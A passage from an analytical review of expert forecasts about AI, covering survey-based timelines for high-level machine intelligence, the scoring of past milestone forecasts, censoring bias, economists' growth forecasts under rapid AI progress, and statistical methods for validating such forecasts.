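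Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science isn't disrupted, but this can't explain much of the gap. For disruption alone to reduce a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, respondents would have to think disruption was more than 90% likely. The order of questions may matter more. Before the question on full automation, respondents consider four specific jobs and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may bring obstacles to mind. Some may also have thought about when companies would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

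Grace's surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that could do every task, so the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for automating every occupation is strange. Sarma and colleagues make it look less strange by using an older definition of HLMI, under which a machine need only do most professions as well as a typical person. Automating every occupation should take longer than that.

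Respondents can also be insensitive to differences in wording that ought to matter. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 296 researchers in 2019–2020, using an easier definition than the 2016 survey. They asked when machines would be better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The 2016 definition covered every task, yet the equivalent date, analysed in the same way, was 2058. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress between the surveys, which would hide the effect of the easier definition. Zhang's team also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the original question again. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could be chance.

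This is evidence against treating the percentiles as beliefs that researchers already held. Many respondents probably work out an answer on the spot, starting from whatever the question brings to mind, as members of the public did when their stock-market forecasts differed depending on whether they were asked for a yearly average or a total. If so, the variance implied by a respondent's answers partly reflects their reaction to how the question was asked.

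The usual reply is that averaging over question forms reduces the bias. Grace and colleagues weight the year and probability forms equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. This is a reasonable default, but how much it helps depends on when HLMI arrives. If it arrives 25 years after the 2023 survey, the two forms will have erred in opposite directions and their average will have been close. But both will have erred in the same direction if it arrives 10 or 60 years after the survey, and the average can then be no better than the closer form.

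The published results average the answers to questions that ask for years and questions that ask for probabilities, but they report tasks and occupations separately, although the answers for those two differ much more. Adamczewski combined all of them, using medians, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that publishing two separate dates lets readers choose the one they like. He found seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and six gave only the one for HLMI. A combined curve avoids this, but its 50% date is far from what either group of respondents said.

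Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, as long as the question wording stays fixed. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Even the question form that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022. Researchers had therefore come to expect faster progress, whichever form is more accurate.

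### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and the median forecasts put 20 of them within ten years. Those dates have now passed, but the best-known scoring only runs to early 2023. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten milestones had been reached by then, compared with the nine implied by the medians.

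These totals don't show whether the forecasts were accurate for individual milestones, since some may have been overdue while others were reached early. But the number reached before their median date must exceed the number overdue by exactly one.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.27 if they had put each one closer by the same factor. Their forecasts therefore showed some skill and no obvious bias towards expecting progress too soon or too late.

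Another copy of Levermore's report, with the same date, gives the main score as 0.21. Changing the verdict on one milestone could produce a difference of that size. If a milestone had a forecast probability of 20%, reclassifying it as reached would raise its penalty from 0.04 to 0.64, adding about 0.02 to the average over 32 milestones.

Whether a milestone has been reached is often debatable. One milestone was a system that plays a game well and can concisely explain its moves. A reader of Levermore's report would have counted it as reached, making eleven milestones instead of ten, because Meta had announced a system in November 2022 that beat people at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation. Levermore counted only public achievements, whereas the surveys define a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, some milestones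 may have been reached before anyone demonstrated them, and a scorer who waits for a demonstration will date them too late.

Some of the published examples are easier to judge than others. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026. By most standards, ChatGPT reached that milestone in late 2022, several years early. They also expected machines to outperform people at translation by 2024. Whether that happened on time depends on the languages and on whether the people are amateurs or professionals. The dates for truck driving (2027), retail work (2031) and surgery (2053) haven't arrived.

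Levermore's work doesn't test the width of the forecasts. Grace and colleagues published a central interval for each milestone, from the year with a 25% chance to the year with a 75% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, half of the milestones should be reached within their intervals. But in early 2023 the median dates of 23 milestones were still in the future, so their intervals hadn't ended either. A count then could have found milestones reached before their intervals began, but hardly any reached after their intervals ended.

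Zhang and colleagues asked about a second set of near-term milestones. Their respondents expected several sooner than the 2016 group had, including assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top-40 song. The largest reported change was for writing a novel that makes the New York Times bestseller list, where the 50% date moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. A 25-year revision in about three years suggests that the earlier date had little basis.

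Part of the revision also depends on how the responses were analysed. The original report on the 2016 survey gave 2049 for the bestseller, not 2059. Zhang's team fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers but combined the curves by taking the medians of the two gamma parameters, which probably accounts for the ten-year difference. For HLMI the two methods gave nearly the same median. Anyone scoring the bestseller forecast will therefore have to choose a method as well as a wording. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also warns that Zhang's team reworded many of the original questions, so some of the apparent changes may not be changes of mind.

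### Why early results make forecasts look too slow

A milestone that arrives earlier than expected can be scored that day, but a late one can't be identified as late until its expected date has passed. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation period ends before the longer waiting times are known.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 30. The milestones then arrive after 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18, 25 and 45 years. These results match the forecasts, since five milestones arrive before the median and five after it, and eight fall within the 80% interval of 2 to 30 years. The table shows how the forecasts would look to someone who considered only the milestones reached so far.

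| Years after the forecast | Milestones reached | Sooner than the median | Later than the median | Average wait for those reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 years |
| 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 years |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8.5 years |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 13.8 years |

After six years, three milestones have been reached, all of them early, by an average of seven years. One arrived before its 80% interval began. A reader might conclude that the forecaster was much too pessimistic about the pace of progress and gave ranges that were too narrow.

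Including the milestones that haven't been reached corrects the problem. After 12 years, four of the ten haven't been reached, and all four are already later than the median, so the correct count is five early and five late. Even before the median date, we can add up the forecaster's probabilities and compare the total with the number of milestones reached. If the forecast gave each milestone a 32% chance within six years, about three of the ten should have been reached by then, and three were. Levermore's score uses this method, so it largely avoids the problem.

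Less formal reviews are more prone to bias from scoring forecasts before their target date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored five of his own forecasts in October 2026. Three outcomes were within his intervals, and he had underestimated progress in the other two. In both of those cases, AI systems had already exceeded the test scores he forecast for the end of the year. A forecast for the same date that was too high couldn't yet have been counted as a miss. Todd says that his revenue forecast may turn out to be too high, but it won't count as a miss before the end of December.

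Censoring explains why the early misses are all in the same direction, but not how large they are. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath, but the best system had already scored 94%.

Todd also discusses the most dramatic case in the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers' median date moved slightly later, from about 2050 (27 years away) in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in December 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems. Todd notes that mathematicians have yet to validate the result formally, which could take years. If they reject it, and no other solved problem meets the description, the forecast will again be untested.

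If the claim holds, the milestone came less than two years into an expected wait of 30 years. If the chance of success is the same each year, a 30-year median implies about a 4% chance of success that soon. This is a large error for one forecast, but the 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks. If each had a 4% chance of being achieved so early, we would expect one or two early successes even if the forecasters were calibrated. Forecasts that were too optimistic will take much longer to identify. In 2023, researchers thought it would be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home, so we can't tell whether that forecast was too optimistic until 2040.

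### The newest dates for general AI

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of researchers in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence as 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, and the date for automating every occupation as 2098. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 69 years to 56 but remains unexplained.

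The survey team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues the team sampled from. The answers also predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026. The date moved so far in a single year after ChatGPT that 2042 is better read as researchers' opinion at the end of 2024 than as their current view.

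In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

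The 2042 and 2050 dates are therefore forecasts of different things. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's definition has neither requirement. The HLMI date assumes that science continues undisrupted, and the gamma curves used to calculate it force the probability to reach 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks HLMI may never be possible. The panel's date assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the panel's unconditional 50% date is later than 2050. The two groups' forecasts are therefore more than eight years apart, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work.

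## Economists' forecasts of growth under fast AI progress

Even someone who knew when general AI would arrive would have to guess how it would affect economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public about growth for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Many of the authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel.

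Respondents forecast average yearly US real GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles both for what they expected overall (the unconditional forecast) and for growth if AI progress is rapid. They gave only a 50th percentile each for slow and moderate progress.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher as quickly as most people. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and a robot can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

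### The forecasts and their spreads

The table gives the median answer at each percentile and two standard deviations, in percentage points. One, the implied standard deviation, is calculated from the median 10th and 90th percentiles. Karger and colleagues got the other by pooling the respondents' whole distributions.

| Respondents | Period and assumption | 10th, 50th, 90th percentile | Implied standard deviation | Pooled standard deviation |
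| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2025–2029, unconditional | 1.0%, 2.5%, 4.0% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Economists | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 1.2%, 3.3%, 5.5% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Economists | 2045–2049, unconditional | 0.4%, 2.5%, 5.0% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Economists | 2045–2049, rapid progress | 1.0%, 3.5%, 7.0% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| AI experts | 2025–2029, unconditional | 1.2%, 2.5%, 4.4% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| AI experts | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2.2%, 3.7%, 6.5% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
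| AI experts | 2045–2049, unconditional | 1.2%, 3.0%, 5.3% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| AI experts | 2045–2049, rapid progress | 2.3%, 5.3%, 9.3% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the superforecasters' median was 4.0% and the public's was 4.5%.

Economists therefore expect fairly ordinary growth even if machines outperform people at most tasks. Their forecast of 3.5% is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives 1992–2001 as the last ten-year period with growth above 3.5%. To explain their forecasts, the economists most often said that new technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. They also pointed to an ageing population and to shortages of energy and chips.

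If the upper half of each range follows a normal curve, the typical economist's forecast implies roughly a 1% chance that growth will average more than 10% in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, and the typical AI expert's implies roughly a 7% chance. Some theoretical models allow for growth well above 10%, because AI that automates research could speed up its own improvement.

### Why pooling gives a wider spread

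For growth in 2025–2029 under rapid AI progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts are 4.3 percentage points apart. Dividing that gap by 2.65 gives an implied standard deviation of 1.6 points. The pooled distribution's 80% range is wider, from 1.21% to 6.42%, and also divided by 2.65 it implies a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

The corresponding variances are about 2.6 and 3.9, a difference of 1.3. The study's published breakdown attributes about a quarter of the pooled variance, or 1.0, to economists' disagreement about the central growth rate. The other 0.3 probably arises because pooling averages the economists' own variances, and a few very wide ranges raise that average above the typical value. The pool also gives more weight to economists who think rapid progress is more likely, so the two variances don't describe quite the same group.

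Karger and colleagues treat the median percentiles as their main results, citing Lichtendahl and colleagues. But nobody has tested whether these economists' individual ranges are wide enough, so the pooled figure is safer for a planner.

When the team pools the distributions, it counts any growth above 10% a year as 10%, so that a few enormous forecasts don't dominate the variance. This cap doesn't affect the economists' range for 2025–2029, because 6.42% is well below it, but it greatly affects the AI experts' pooled forecasts for 2045–2049. Under rapid progress, their pooled standard deviation is 2.5 points, slightly less than the typical expert's 2.6, although pooling should give a larger figure.

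The AI experts disagree widely. A quarter of them put their central forecast at 10% or more, and another quarter put it at 3.1% or less. If the central forecasts are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 5 points, and an uncapped pool would have a standard deviation of between 5 and 6. The published figure is less than half of that. (The team also dropped about one in eight of the AI experts from this calculation for inconsistent answers, which may have reduced it further.)

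A cap is reasonable for describing where most opinion lies, but it removes the outcomes that would matter most to anyone planning for rapid progress. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. They present it as an illustration, not a forecast. In the capped pool, a respondent's 10% chance of 15% growth would count the same as a 10% chance of exactly 10% growth.

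### The unconditional ranges and past growth

Past growth is a check on the unconditional forecasts. In official figures, US growth averaged between about 1.2% and 4.0% in each of the nine five-year periods from 1980–1984 to 2020–2024. The standard deviation of those averages is about 0.9 percentage points. If the periods start in 1950 instead, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points, because growth was faster in the early decades.

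The typical economist's implied standard deviation for 2025–2029 is 1.1 percentage points, so the range is about as wide as past variation would justify. The finance chiefs' ranges for one-year stock returns implied only a third of the market's actual variation. The economists saw a chart of past five-year averages as they answered, which may have helped.

The typical economist's unconditional standard deviation is about 50% larger for 2045–2049 than for 2025–2029. Some widening makes sense, because the underlying growth rate has 20 more years to change. It is unclear whether this is enough, since Lunsford and West found that even good statistical models gave intervals that became too narrow at very long horizons.

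No such check exists for the rapid scenario, because nobody has observed an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. The spread for that scenario comes entirely from respondents' judgement.

### Checks on consistency

Karger and colleagues emailed experts whose forecasts looked inconsistent with one another and invited them to make changes. They flagged, for example, an unconditional forecast that was higher than all three scenario forecasts or lower than all three. If the person didn't correct this error, the team dropped their answers for that outcome. Of the economists' 69 forecasts for 2025–2029, 66 remained. These were also consistent as a group. Their median forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.47%, close to the unconditional forecast of 2.5%.

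The team also flagged people who expected AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents. This is a sensible way to find typing errors, and the team said in its emails that nobody had to change a forecast they believed. But it also encourages dissenters, but not the majority, to reconsider, which could make the group look more certain than it was. The revisions and exclusions lowered the economists' median for 2025–2029 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' median for 2045–2049 from 4.5% to 4.0%.

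These checks used only the central forecasts, but the outer percentiles can also be inconsistent. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and has a median forecast of 5% growth if it happens. The overall chance of growth above 5% is then at least 15%, so the economist can't consistently put the chance of growth above 4% at only 10%.

Karger and colleagues detected errors of this kind when they calculated the variance that each person's answers implied for slow and moderate progress together. For some people it was negative, which is impossible. In their detailed results for growth, this happened with 7% of economists for 2025–2029 and 16% for 2045–2049, and with about 40% of the public. (The main text gives a range of 11% to 21% for economists across all the outcomes.) Some of these failures may come from fitting a normal curve to a lopsided forecast, but the public's failure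 rate is still a reason not to rely much on the spread of its answers.

Passing these consistency tests is weak evidence of accuracy. A respondent could pass by forecasting 2.5% for every period and scenario, without knowing anything about AI or economics. Failing is more informative, because contradictory percentiles can't all be right.

### Who answered

The team invited 4,866 experts. Of these, 147 completed the survey, and 121 of those met its criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Only 26% of them had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those invited.

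To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economist. They adjusted the weights repeatedly until the sample matched the invitation list on experience and continent. The economist with the most weight counts 13 times as much as the one with the least.

Reweighting lowered the median growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. That half-point difference is as large as the gap between the published medians for economists and superforecasters, so the choice of economists matters about as much as the choice between the two groups. Reweighting also can't correct for traits that the team left out of the calculation. About 10% of participants had at least 10,000 citations, compared with 26% of those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting also only makes the sample resemble the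 people invited, and nobody knows whether the forecasts of everyone invited would be more accurate.

A repeat of the survey in February 2026 provides a more useful test. LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version, and the 54 economists among them gave the same unconditional median for 2025–2029, 2.5%. But their typical range was wider, at 0.6% to 5.0% compared with 1.0% to 4.0% in the original survey. The implied standard deviation is 1.7 points for the LEAP economists and 1.1 for the original sample, so LEAP's implied variance is more than twice as large. Under rapid progress, the two standard deviations were much closer, at 1.7 and 1.6 points.

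With samples this small, some of the difference may be chance. But the central forecast was easier to reproduce than the spread around it, so it is risky to put the variance implied by a single survey straight into a model.

### What the economists disagree about

Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they disagree about what the same progress would do to the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the pooled variance into four parts. They treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario because they hadn't asked for outer percentiles for either.

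| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for about 16% of the total for 2025–2029, much less than the roughly half that Murphy and colleagues found in LEAP's first forecasts. Nearly all of that 16% is disagreement about growth within a given scenario, so Karger and colleagues conclude that economists mainly disagree about the economics.

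Working back from the published shares shows why disagreement about the probability of rapid AI progress explains little of the variation in economists' growth forecasts. The pooled forecast for 2025–2029 is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, and economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Multiplying the two shows that this disagreement changes their growth forecasts by about 0.08 points. By comparison, their expectations for growth within a scenario differ by about 0.6 points.

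A simpler comparison supports this. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2% for the others. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group's median was lower, at 3.3% compared with 3.5%.

Timing partly explains the result for 2025–2029, though. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends a year earlier. If the most powerful systems arrive in 2030, even an economist who expects them to transform the economy should forecast similar growth through 2029 in every scenario.

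The scenarios stop in 2030, which is a problem for 2045–2049. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 can expect very different systems in 2045, and the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about economics. The 19.4% in the table therefore includes disagreement about both AI and economics.

Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 16.8% and 60%. But economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so the hidden disagreement probably explains no more than about a tenth of the disagreement about growth.

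Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both assume rapid progress may have different systems in mind, because each scenario combines many abilities, from writing novels to doing household chores. The researchers think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. But this pattern suggests that many respondents thought the rapid scenario's combination of abilities was unrealistic and forecast growth for a somewhat different one.

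### Criticism of the scenarios and the sample

*Groupthink*, a blog post by a linguist who drafted it with AI help, objects that all three scenarios are too optimistic about AI. The slow scenario includes literature reviews at the level of a PhD student, which the linguist considers moderate progress. Karger and colleagues had told respondents that reasonable people might disagree with the labels and asked them to choose the best overall match. This adequately answers the objection when it comes to estimating probabilities, since respondents could ignore the labels and read the descriptions. But someone who expects AI to stall completely still has to choose the slow scenario, so growth "under slow progress" covers a wide range of outcomes for AI.

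The post also criticises the question about scenario probabilities, which asks people to imagine a panel of experts in 2030 and estimate which scenario most of them would pick. That is demanding for members of the public, who earned $30 or $40 for the whole survey, while economists earned $100 an hour for at least five hours. The wording fixes the flaw in LEAP's earlier question, which asked for each scenario's share of the votes rather than its chance of getting the most. But the team showed respondents the average answers to that earlier question, including 47.9% for moderate progress, and the economists' average for that scenario was 47.4%.

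According to the post, dropping inconsistent answers selects for statistical skill in the public sample. The numbers are compatible with this, since about a quarter of the public's growth forecasts for 2025–2029 failed the basic check and the team didn't contact those people to let them correct mistakes. Karger and colleagues say that the results for every group except economists describe only the people they recruited.

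They also raise the more serious possibility that respondents stayed too close to past growth because the survey displayed it so prominently. A chart of past growth is useful for an unconditional forecast, but for a scenario without precedent, it may lead people to start from past growth rates without good reason. The team could have tested this by showing the chart to a random half of the sample.

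### What can be scored, and when

The first official growth figures for 2025–2029 will come out early in 2030, and the figures for 2045–2049 will come out in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the forecasts as falsifiable and expects to learn over time whose predictions are most accurate.

We will learn very little about that from the growth outcome for 2025–2029, because every group's unconditional median was 2.4% or 2.5%. If growth averages 3%, the total pinball penalty for the median percentiles will be 0.55 for economists and 0.57 for AI experts. Individuals' forecasts differ more, but they will all be scored against the same outcome. The survey also asked for percentiles for four other outcomes in 2030: unemployment, household income, the wealth of the richest tenth and the share of adults in the labour force. However, one recession could affect most of these together.

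The groups do disagree about growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, but those forecasts can be scored only if rapid progress happens. If it does, the economists' percentiles will have the lower penalty when growth averages between 3.5% and 4.5%, and the AI experts' will when it averages more than 4.5%. With growth of 4%, the penalties would be 0.85 for the economists and 1.35 for the AI experts, and with 6% they would be 1.85 and 1.05. One five-year average from one country would therefore decide the comparison.

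The team collected percentile ranges only for the rapid scenario, where uncertainty matters most. The economists considered that scenario the least likely, and estimated an 86% chance that AI progress will be slow or moderate instead. In that case the ranges can never be scored, because nobody will know how fast the economy would have grown with rapid progress. Only the median forecast for the scenario that occurs can then be compared with actual growth.

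Scoring the conditional forecasts fairly will also require a real panel to decide which scenario occurred, since the survey only told respondents to imagine one in 2030. The panel might split if AI is far better than people at research but clumsy at handling dishes, and its decision would determine which growth forecasts are scored.

Some evidence should arrive much sooner, because respondents also gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for five short-term quantities: US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in output and in labour productivity over the year to the end of 2026, and the annual recurring revenue of the largest AI-focused company at the end of 2026. These work like seed questions whose answers come later, and four of them are close to the main subject. But five questions are too few to judge one person. If the outcomes are independent, a respondent with well-calibrated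 80% ranges has about a 6% chance of missing three or more, and a respondent whose ranges contain only half of outcomes has a 50% chance of missing two or fewer.

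## Which validation methods work for AI forecasts

Twelve specialists, most of them with experience in economics or forecasting, rated validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest research priorities for AI forecasting (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists calibration against true values as a key unresolved challenge. Researchers can test AI forecasts the same way they tested forecasts of stock returns, growth and energy costs, but each test depends on assumptions that often fail for AI.

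### Counting how often intervals contain the outcome

Measuring coverage works if there are enough independent outcomes. The chance that well-judged 80% intervals contain exactly k of n independent outcomes is:

chance = (number of ways to choose k from n) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k)

If a group's 80% intervals are well calibrated, the chance of five or fewer hits on ten questions is about 3% (2.6% for exactly five, 0.6% for four and 0.1% for three or fewer). A group that scores this low has therefore probably given intervals that are too narrow. But a forecaster whose "80%" intervals contain only 65% of outcomes in the long run would get five or fewer hits only a quarter of the time, so ten questions would usually fail to reveal the problem.

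Twenty questions about AI may be worth much less than ten independent ones. If n forecast errors each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent errors has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the formula used earlier for energy technologies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones.

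The figure of 1.9 applies to tests of whether forecasts were too low or too high on average. Correlated errors matter less for coverage, because a hit depends on the size of an error, not its direction. If the errors are normal and the intervals are centred correctly, a correlation of 0.5 between errors becomes a correlation of about 0.16 between hits. Twenty questions then provide about as much information as five independent ones. The standard error of the coverage rate is 18 percentage points, so even a well-calibrated group could easily score 60%.

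AI test scores tend to rise together because companies build general-purpose models and report the same model's scores on many tests. When OpenAI announced o3 during the 2025 survey, for example, the best reported scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both jumped. If a new training method works better than forecasters expected, their forecasts are likely to be too low on most tests that year.

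A correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a single underlying factor explains around 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. If many tests are all equally correlated, that implies a correlation of about 0.8 between any two of them. But this figure describes how scores vary across models. Forecasters already expect newer models to do better at everything, so forecasters' errors could be less correlated than the scores.

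Questions about other effects of AI add some variety, which makes the forecasts less likely to all be wrong for the same reason. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI reports that about 0.6% did, so forecasters overestimated public concern in the same year that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the project's own scenario, but its valuation was well behind. However, forecasting public opinion or company valuations takes different knowledge from forecasting what AI can do.

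Survey teams would gain more by spreading their questions over several years than by asking them all in one. Suppose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years. Four new questions a year for five years then provide as much information as eight independent questions, while twenty questions in a single year provide as much as 1.9. This only works if panelists make fresh forecasts each year. If they forecast all five years on the same day, a surprise in the first year will affect every later result.

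### Comparing ranges with past variability

A comparison with history needs a stable process and a long record. Lunsford and West had about 150 years of economic data and set aside the first 48 to estimate their models. Few AI series cover even ten years, and many benchmarks stop being useful after about two.

With five yearly changes, the estimated standard deviation is very uncertain. If the changes are normal and independent, the 90% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.65 to 2.4 times the estimate, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 times for 30 yearly changes. If an expert's range implies half the standard deviation seen in the past, 30 years of data would be good evidence that the range is too narrow, unless the expert knows something that the record doesn't show. With only five years, the estimate from past data could be too high. Monthly data would give a better estimate of short-term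 variation, but wouldn't show how often the underlying trend changes.

Another problem is that benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. As models improve, their scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom and top and quickly in the middle. If the curve is logistic, an improvement that raises one model's score from 2% to 13% would raise another's from 30% to 76%, and a third's from 90% to 98.5%. Past changes in the score are therefore a poor guide to future changes, even if the models are improving at a constant rate.

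For the same reason, a narrow range near the ceiling is not necessarily overprecise. Two forecasters can be equally unsure how capable models will be even when one gives an 80% range of 22% to 78% (median 50%) and the other gives 84% to 99% (median 95%).

The ceiling can also be hard to determine. RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems in the 2025 survey, isn't scored in percentages. Pimpale and colleagues assume a maximum score of 1.67, while Epoch AI calculates 1.82 from the survey's background information. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit.

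Researchers can partly avoid the ceiling by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability, so researchers can keep measuring progress with harder tests once easier ones no longer separate the models. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which would add 1.65 units in three years if that pace held. According to the paper, this is a naive extrapolation, and the trend may already have changed.

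Logarithms of task length, cost or computing power suit the method better, because a steady growth rate becomes a straight line with no ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs has doubled about every nine months. Task length can also grow exponentially even as accuracy gains shrink, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes in discussing earlier work. If one wrong step fails a task, a model with 99% accuracy per step will complete half of all 69-step tasks. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles the task length it can complete half the time to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.75% doubles that length again.

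Extrapolating a long series on an open-ended scale has worked at least once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. People remember this one success because it came true, but it used 30 years of data, which hardly any current AI measure has.

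A change in the growth rate can quickly make historical variation irrelevant, even on a logarithmic scale. Task length grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. Progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the research, or slow down if training text runs short. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They also describe how Moore's law became a target that the whole chip industry planned around. A trend like that may be unusually steady while companies keep investing to maintain it, and then break when they stop.

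The data for these better-suited quantities are also getting worse. Companies no longer publish the computing power used to train most leading models, and METR considers its estimates of task length unreliable above 16 hours.

### Using seed questions to score AI experts

Seed questions are useful only if good calibration on them carries over to the real forecast, so Colson and Cooke recommend seeds close to the subject of the study. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes performance weighting as standard in high-stakes fields, but nobody appears to have published a study that scores AI experts with the classical model and weights their forecasts of AI progress by those scores.

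Survey teams have mostly relied on credentials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts who gave probability distributions for the harm AI might cause over five years. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. These requirements are a sensible check of subject knowledge, but they don't test whether someone can express uncertainty accurately.

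Some teams check whether experts' answers are consistent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers. One expert's figure was only a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from. Another gave identical estimates for easy and hard benchmark tasks, although AI that can do harder tasks should help attackers more. Such checks can catch careless answers, but the paper points out that all the experts might still be far from the truth.

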